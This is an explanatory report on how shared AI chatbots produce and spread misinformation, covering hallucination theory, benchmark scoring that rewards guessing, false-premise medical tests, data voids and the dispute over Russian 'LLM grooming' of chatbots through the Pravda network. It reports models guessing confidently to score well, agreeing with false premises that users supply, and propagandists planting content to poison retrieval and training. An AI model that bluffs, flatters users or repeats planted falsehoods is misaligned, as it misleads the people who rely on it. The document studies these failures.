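# How errors and bias in shared AI chatbots spread misinformation, and what public agencies can do

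## What does it mean for misinformation to spread through a shared chatbot?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Chatbots have become another source of it since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. They answer questions in ordinary language, and some of their answers are wrong. Because most people use the same few chatbots, one product's mistake can reach many people who have no contact with one another, and some of them repeat it. In September 2025, for example, people repeated an error by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had misdated footage of police and protesters clashing in London. The Metropolitan Police had to correct the claim publicly.

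Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive people. Propagandists try to get their material into chatbots' answers, but a chatbot can also mislead people without a propagandist's help.

### How chatbots and search summaries work

Every chatbot uses a large language model, or model for short, which is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a huge collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program gives high probability to the words that come next. To write an answer, the program takes the text so far, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text so far is "You can renew a passport", the model might give a 40% probability to "online", 25% to "by", and the rest to thousands of other continuations. Most products pick with some randomness,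 so two people who type the same question can get differently worded answers, and occasionally different facts.

A chatbot is a product that a company builds around a model by adding standing instructions, a record of the conversation and often a connection to the web. An AI search summary is an answer that a model writes above the links on a search page; Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, makes a similar distinction in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025). It describes traditional search as returning a ranked list of links, a chatbot as answering from selected sources and taking follow-up questions, and a summary as condensing selected sources at the top of the list. People open a chatbot on purpose, but about 30% of UK searches now show a summary, usually to someone who was not looking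 for one, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search*.

Both products may use retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually web pages, for the model to use when it answers. The software runs a search and adds text from a few of the results to the user's question, and the model predicts its answer from the combined text. The answer therefore depends heavily on which pages the search returns. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, which doesn't include anything that happened after training ended.

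A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025) describes a distinction from computer science between faithfulness errors and factualness errors. A faithfulness error departs from the source material given to the model, such as giving a deadline of 31 March when the tax office's page lists 31 January. A factualness error departs from real-world facts. An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Google's AI Overviews, for example, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers, correctly reporting its content but presenting the joke as fact.

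Bias is a systematic slant in what a model says, omits or cites. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos light is biased, whereas one that wobbles by a kilo either way has random error. Everyone in the household who uses the biased scale will underestimate their weight by the same amount. A biased answer can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Broadcast and contagion

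A falsehood can reach a population by broadcast or by contagion. In a broadcast, many people get it from one source, such as a radio station that reads out the wrong polling date. In contagion, each person passes it to others, as when a rumour goes round an office.

A broadcast reaches its audience more or less at once, and that audience stops growing when the station stops. Contagion, in which people pass a claim to one another, can continue without the station, and its size depends mainly on how many new people each hearer tells on average. A rumour grows if that number is above one, until it runs short of people who have not heard it, and fades if the number is below one. Suppose 10,000 people hear the wrong polling date on the radio and each hearer tells an average of 0.2 others. They tell 2,000 people, who tell 400, who tell 80, and the total settles near 12,500. Four in five of those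 people heard the date directly from the radio, so counting only the retellings would miss most of the spread. A falsehood can therefore become widespread with very little contagion if the broadcast is large.

A popular chatbot resembles the radio station, except that it composes a separate answer for each user instead of sending everyone the same signal. If its errors were random, one voter would get a wrong date, another a wrong address, and most would get neither. Many people would be misinformed, but they would not share the same false belief. A chatbot broadcasts misinformation in the full sense only if its errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur on the same questions and in the same direction.

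### An answer that nobody else sees

A newspaper that prints a wrong dosage prints it identically in every copy. A pharmacist who spots the mistake can write in, and the paper can run a correction that reaches roughly the same readers. A chatbot's wrong dosage appears on one screen, in words that may never recur. The user has a copy in the chat history and the company may have one in its logs, but no pharmacist is reading either. If the company later fixes the fault, the people who asked last month have no particular reason to ask again. (Chatbots that reply publicly on social networks are an exception, since outsiders can see those replies and dispute them.)

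Privacy is one reason people ask chatbots about their health. When YouGov asked 2,100 UK adults in July 2026 what advantages AI tools have for health information, 37% chose availability at any time, 22% the chance to explore a subject privately, and 21% being able to ask without feeling judged. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may never show the chatbot's answer to a friend or relative who might notice an error. But embarrassment also slows the spread of errors from person to person, because few people will post such an answer online.

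From production to recirculation, a false answer can go through five stages:

1. A model produces it, either from what it absorbed in training or from a page it retrieved.
2. Many users receive it, if the same error recurs when other people ask.
3. Some of them believe it.
4. Some pass it on to people who never asked, which is onward sharing.
5. Some of what they publish joins the pages that models later retrieve or train on. This closes a feedback loop.

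Most false answers stop before the last stage. If a million people ask a question, 2% get a false answer, half of those believe it and one believer in twenty posts it, there are 20,000 recipients, 10,000 believers and 500 posts. The numbers are invented, but they show that the spread of a false answer depends on how many people ask and what they do next, as well as on the error rate. Some false answers skip some of the five stages. A website that publishes chatbot text without checking it can take an error straight from the first stage to the last without anyone having to believe it.

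### How many people are asking

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, provides the broadest recent figures for the United States. About half of adults use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily, and about four in ten use them to search for information. Use is concentrated enough that a fault in ChatGPT alone could affect 44% of adults. Gemini is second, used by about a quarter. AI summaries reach more people, with 60% of adults reading them and another 10% unsure whether they do.

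British figures are similar. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of adults use AI tools, rising to 79% of those aged 16 to 24. A survey of about 30,700 people by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) found that 56% had used AI that generates text or speech in the previous three months. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) quotes Ofcom data showing that three-quarters of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes. In the DSIT survey, 74% of adults worried that information from AI might be inaccurate, and 64% worried about the spread of false or misleading information.

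News is a smaller part of this than public debate about AI and misinformation might suggest. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries surveyed use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) records no increase in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany, and notes that Google mostly doesn't show AI Overviews for hard news searches. In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest.

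The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. It is harder to tell whether users check that news. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. These figures suggest that slightly under half of users regularly look at the source, though the figures are self-reported and people tend to overstate such habits. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people in six countries consistently follow the links in AI answers on search pages, while 28% rarely or never do.

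*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, where a wrong answer could do harm quickly. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and a person wrongly reassured that a symptom is nothing to worry about may well call the answer helpful.

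Chatbot use is hardest to count when people are looking for official information, such as tax rules, benefits and deadlines. In the DSIT survey, 16% of people who used generative AI and answered online had used it for legal or financial issues, a category that only partly overlaps with official information. ChatGPT sends more visitors to the British government's website than any other AI service, according to Government Transformation's *New data reveals growth in GOV.UK website and app use*, but referrals don't include people who read the answer without clicking through. GDS counted more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people in the weeks after it quietly released the government's own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in March 2026. Demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. These numbers are tiny compared with the website's roughly one billion visits a year. For now, most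 people who ask a chatbot such questions are presumably using a commercial one.

If these surveys are roughly right, a recurring error about a medicine in a search summary could reach far more people than an error about this morning's news in a chatbot.

### Does a hallucination count as misinformation?

Researchers usually separate misinformation from disinformation by intent, and a model has none. Shao addresses this problem in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), an essay for the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* that proposes a framework for studying hallucinations. Shao adopts a broad definition of misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. Hallucinations plainly fit that definition, and Shao accordingly calls them "a distinct form of misinformation" in the opening, but "technically and conceptually different from misinformation"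 in the conclusion.

The two statements conflict as written, but the conclusion is probably about *human* misinformation, which the essay contrasts with AI hallucination. People spread falsehoods because they reason badly, want something to be true, or mean to deceive, whereas hallucinations come from flawed training data, an opaque training process and weak checks on output. Shao ranks cases by how much control people have over the particular falsehood. Someone who uses AI to make a deceptive video has a great deal of control, developers whose well-meant safeguards distort an answer have some, and hardly anyone has control over a hallucination. Shao takes a firmer position in *Beyond Misinformation*, which presents an earlier version of the framework. There, Shao argues that hallucinations should be treated as a category of misinformation because they can shape beliefs and decisions as other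 falsehoods do.

The label matters if it changes the remedy, and Shao thinks it does. Fact-checking and accuracy nudges (prompts that ask people to consider whether something is true) often assume that someone is communicating intentionally, and a hallucination has no identifiable author to challenge. This argument is only partly convincing. An accuracy nudge works on the person about to share a claim, so it can work whether the claim came from a person or a chatbot. Fact-checkers can also test a claim without knowing who wrote it, though they have to see it first, which is difficult when it sits in a private conversation. And somebody can sometimes be held to account. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, one of the essay's examples, the airline faced the legal consequences.

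It is simpler to use "misinformation" to describe the content and "hallucination" to describe how a model came to produce it. The same sentence can then change category as it spreads. For example, a chatbot might invent a safe dose of a supplement for children, and a parent who trusts the answer might post it in a school group. The answer is a hallucination, and it is also misinformation from the moment the parent reads it. If a seller who knows the dose is wrong copies the post into an advertisement, it becomes disinformation.

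## Why do language models state things that are false?

A model that answers without retrieval relies on what its training made probable, and a false statement can be as probable as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

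Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, pretraining, creates a tendency to invent facts, and that the second, post-training, fails to remove it. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adjust it to give useful answers, partly by using people's ratings of its replies.

### Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one

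Some false answers repeat false training text, such as a popular myth. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce a model that makes false statements even if the training text contained no errors.

The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays. Half are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones drawn evenly at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and invalid otherwise. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly:

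rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text made up of those statements.

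Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday. If we ignore leap years and the answer "I don't know", one date is true and 364 are false. Nothing in the text favours any date, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. The only mistake is the true date, but true statements make up half the pile, so the sorting error rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate of a model that picks evenly among 365 dates.

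A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would be very poor at imitating text in which people often state birthdays, and pretraining trains models to imitate text well. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities above the threshold are too high or too low could fit the text better by rescaling them. The formula therefore implies that a pretrained model can avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by being badly calibrated.

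Spelling, by contrast, follows regular patterns that a model can learn from many examples, so it easily tells good spelling from bad and rarely misspells words. Models can still make errors when a pattern exists but they represent it badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Counting letters is hard for models because they process text in fragments of words. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

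### Facts that appear only once

The mathematician Alan Turing devised a method that helps estimate, from the training data, how many birthdays a model will lack. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. Many one-off catches suggest that many species are still missing from the collection.

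Kalai and colleagues analyze facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem lowers this minimum by a correction that shrinks as the training data grow. For a well-calibrated model, the correction is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about one point with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum.

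In the theorem, the facts a model encountered only once indicate how many others it never encountered. A model with perfect memory would still retain the facts it encountered once, but real models are presumably less reliable on these too, since a neural network doesn't store facts as a database does. Either way, models err more often on facts that rarely appear. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, contrasts national capitals, which appear constantly and on which models rarely err, with dates from a single obituary and details from the notes of a town meeting. It also reports that follow-up experiments largely bear out the predicted relationship.

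Academic references fit the theory less well. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which tested models on the medicine of critically ill neurological patients, found that more than a quarter of their references matched no real publication. Many had plausible authors, real journal titles and page numbers. The theory would predict few invented references, because a published article usually appears in many places, including its author's web page and other articles' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way the model stores information may be the cause, as with letter counting. That is a reasonable guess, but it means that the share of one-off facts gives only a minimum for the error rate.

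### Why training and tests reward guessing

Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but it also teaches the model people's preferences. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can get better ratings by sounding sure.

Kalai and colleagues put more weight on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, declining to answer or admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Under the usual scoring, guessing can't lower a score and may raise it. For example, someone who doesn't know a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns 1/365 of a point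 on average, while not answering earns zero.

The remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

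| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Some specialised tests already used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the mainstream benchmarks and stating the rule in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

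In their 2026 experiment, they gave four models 4,326 factual questions and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a change that removed about two-thirds of the errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

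The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination they cause, which would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be.

A model can use a confidence threshold to decide when to answer only if its probabilities roughly match how often it is right. The evidence on this is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models estimated their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Published results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration after pretraining but worse calibration after post-training. So a model may have some of the information it needs to decide when to abstain, but post-training may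 make that information less reliable.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions differ mostly in how they define hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, including declining to answer. Their definition therefore counts both "I don't know" and an invented dose as hallucinations, though these are very different failures for someone asking about a medicine.

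### Questions that contain a falsehood

Language models sometimes state false things because the user's question contains a false premise. If a question mentions a disease that doesn't exist, for example, a model may accept the premise and elaborate on it. One likely reason is that a case history that names a disease is usually followed by a discussion of that disease, and rarely by someone objecting that it is imaginary. Post-training may add to the problem, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

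In *Large Language Models Demonstrate Widespread Hallucinations for Clinical Decision Support* (*Communications Medicine*, 2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether language models accept false details in a prompt. They wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, as Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real. Six models received 300 cases, and under default settings their hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A one-line caution that the case might contain inaccuracies cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choices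 less random made little difference.

Those models are now old, and some later ones do far better. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* covers 57 models and 200 invented microbe names. It found that GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown and Grok 4 96%, but a small Llama model only 8%. However, the instructions explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species, and Omar and colleagues' default test did not. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the wording of the question as well as progress in the models.

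Medical questions remain harder. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that Mount Sinai researchers, in a follow-up study with 20 models and more than three million queries, found that even leading models of the time could accept fabricated medical facts. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent brand of brace. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained at least one hallucination by the study's broadest definition, but only 13% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other hallucinations were references that the researchers couldn't verify. Across the models, the broad rate ranged from 73% to 100%, and the rate of hallucinations that could change treatment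 ranged from 10% to 16%. A single rate that counts doubtful references and invented treatments alike is therefore a poor measure of danger. Allaf and Ozcan also warn that their questions were a stress test and don't reflect ordinary use.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it would be wrong to quote the 2025 figures as describing a current chatbot.

### How often are current models wrong?

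When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% during the launch and later changed them back. OpenAI attributed such revisions to normal variation between test runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) gave barely any detail about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions.

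OpenAI described its method more fully for an earlier model, GPT-5.2. It gave the model prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and had a second model with web access check the replies for factual errors. The result estimates how often the model makes factual errors in ordinary use, though it depends on how many errors the second model catches.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs a harder test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero, which is the scoring rule above with t at 0.5. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, answering 79% of questions correctly for a net score of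 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly and gives no full answer to the remaining 9%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model *failed to get right*, not among all questions. The figures above imply a rate of roughly 57% (12 out of 21) for Fable 5.2, so when the model lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, so they give wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all questions.

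A model of little use can also get a low rate on this measure, by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the older version of the test.

Models that recall more facts are not always more cautious about answering. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, ranked first on the test for factual recall but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Users of the newer model get more answers but have no easy way to tell which of the extra ones are false.

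### Rare, local and recent facts

A chatbot's average error rate depends on which questions are counted. In an invented example, people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions, 9,800 about well-documented matters and 200 about obscure ones. It gets 1% of the first group wrong and 40% of the second, which makes 98 errors and 80 errors, or an overall rate of 1.8%. The obscure questions are 2% of the total but produce almost half of the errors. Someone who asks mostly about obscure matters would therefore see an error rate far above 1.8%.

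Local information is especially likely to fall in the second group. Thousands of pages explain how vaccines work, but the opening hours of one town's vaccination clinic may appear on a single page, or may have been missing when the developers collected their text. The model's training text includes many examples of clinic hours, so it can produce plausible hours for any town, even if they are false.

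Language models can also get recent changes wrong, because developers stop collecting training text months before they release a model. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, a list on a personal website, gives 31 August 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The cutoff for GPT-4o was October 2023, and the model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, more than two years later.

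An outdated fact may be common in the training text. If a tax threshold stood for ten years and changed last month, the training text contains thousands of pages with the old figure and none with the new one. The model can then give the old figure with high confidence, so telling it to abstain when unsure won't help. Retrieval is meant to supply the current page, although fetched documents introduce errors of their own.

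## What goes wrong when a chatbot looks things up?

Retrieval can correct an outdated answer only if the software runs a search, finds the right page and gives the model the right part of it. In late May and early June 2025, public broadcasters asked several chatbots who the pope was. Francis had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot could all search the web, but RNZ (2025) reported that each named Francis in at least one answer.

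### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a woman in Michigan moved house in August and asks a chatbot in October, "Can I still register to vote?" Companies publish little about how their products search, and the details differ, but a typical product goes through six steps:

1. The model either answers from memory or requests a search.
2. It turns the question into search terms, such as "Michigan voter registration deadline 2026".
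3. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match those terms and by signs of quality, such as how many other sites link to them.
4. The software cuts the top pages into passages and keeps the few that best match the question. Many systems convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
5. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages together.
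6. The model, or a separate program, attaches links to the pages that should support each statement.

Users rarely control whether a chatbot searches. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on Russian disinformation. According to its methodological appendix, the study left each chatbot to search or not, as most users would.

Small failure rates add up over six steps. If each step had a hypothetical 97% chance of going right, and failures were independent, all six would go right only about 83% of the time (0.97⁶). A product can therefore give many faulty answers even if no single step fails often.

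Steps 3 and 4 look for pages on the right subject but don't check whether they are true or current. An official page about the 2024 deadline matches the woman's question almost as well as the 2026 page, and other sites have had two more years to link to it.

### How the steps fail

Chatbots tend to search in a slanted way when the question is slanted. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for leading ones such as "Why did NATO start the war in Ukraine?", and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian claim. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because evidence for a claim has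 to come from sources that publish it.

A chatbot's search can rank an old page above a newer one. When a broadcaster asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gizmodo reports that the source was a BBC article from 2006. The article was relevant and from a reputable publisher, but it was 19 years old.

A chatbot can also present satire as fact when the passage it retrieves lacks the signs that it is a joke. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment from the station, including a lewd pun, as if it were reporting. A listener would recognise the satire from the programme's title and tone, but a few sentences of transcript convey little of either.

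The model can also misread a correct page, which is a faithfulness error. If the Michigan page gives a later deadline for registering in person than for registering online, a model that mixes them up may cause the woman to miss the online deadline. In the BBC's first study of chatbots, published in February 2025, the answers often distorted the BBC articles they used.

Finally, a link may not support the sentence beside it. Gemini's answer about Musk credited Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper the *Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. Readers may take a link as proof that someone has checked the statement.

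### News answers in 18 countries

The Radio France example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, most of them European, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether they separated opinion from fact, and on whether the chatbot had added any slant to the broadcaster's reporting.

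Reviewers in the BBC/EBU study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The researchers' accompanying toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
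| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with significant sourcing failures. An answer with no links could count as one even if every sentence in it was true, so the 20% for accuracy is a better guide to misinformation. The questions also began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This made it easy to check how chatbots treat a known source, but it may have produced more false attributions than ordinary questions do, since a model that can't find a Radio France article may still credit Radio France.

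Some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The death toll kept changing, so articles that had been correct went out of date, and the trade war question required judgement as well as facts.

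The chatbots were already improving. In the BBC's comparison of answers about its own journalism, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the second round, which included extra ones on local and national issues. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The products tested in 2025 are now well out of date, so the types of error in the study are more useful than its percentages.

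### Data voids

A data void is a subject with few reliable pages, so a search for it returns mostly poor ones. The idea comes from research on search engines, which rank pages against one another and usually return the best match available, even if it is bad.

If the software passes five pages to the model, a question about vaccine safety will usually bring up sound ones, because there are thousands to choose from. But if only three pages anywhere mention a particular rumour, and the person who started it wrote all three, the model gets all three.

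*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives an example. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the attack had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said he did not exist. Newspapers don't normally report on invented people, so a search for the name found mostly the false story, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it.

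Voids can form without any propagandist, for example around local rules, in small languages or in the first hours after an event. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers flag topics discussed mainly on obscure sites. Such a flag could prompt a chatbot not to answer, but it would also apply to many true stories that only small local outlets have covered.

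### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish claims from Russian state media and similar sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They argue that the network exists to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Both work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells AI developers data for blocking it.

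John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives online could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Russian network had carried. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the falsehood, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

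Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025 and got a much lower figure. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, nearly all of them from Copilot, but only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim.

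All 34 Pravda citations came from the ten questions about obscure details, five of them borrowed from NewsGuard. The other three questions concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had already debunked, and they produced no Pravda citations. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because better pages are missing. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. NewsGuard's published figures do separate these two kinds of answer, but outsiders can't check how it sorted them.

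The two explanations are compatible, because "data void" describes why a search returns a bad page and "grooming" describes why someone put it there. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would have the most success on subjects that nobody else covers, so citations that cluster on obscure questions are as consistent with deliberate planting as with a lack of other coverage. Riddle also argues that the findings don't contradict each other.

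The main disagreement is over how often ordinary users see the results, and the evidence favours Alyukov and colleagues. Only about one in ten answers to their ten obscure questions cited Pravda, and most people never ask such questions. Only two of the links that Maristany de las Casas found came from the network. The risk may be higher in smaller languages. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

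Neither side's tests can show whether Pravda articles have affected the models' training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training text, along with other signs that models had been trained on them. This makes an effect on training more plausible, but developers filter such archives, and an article's presence in one doesn't show that it changed any answer.

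Blocking Pravda's sites would achieve little by either account. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but repeated the same claims from other Russian propaganda sites.

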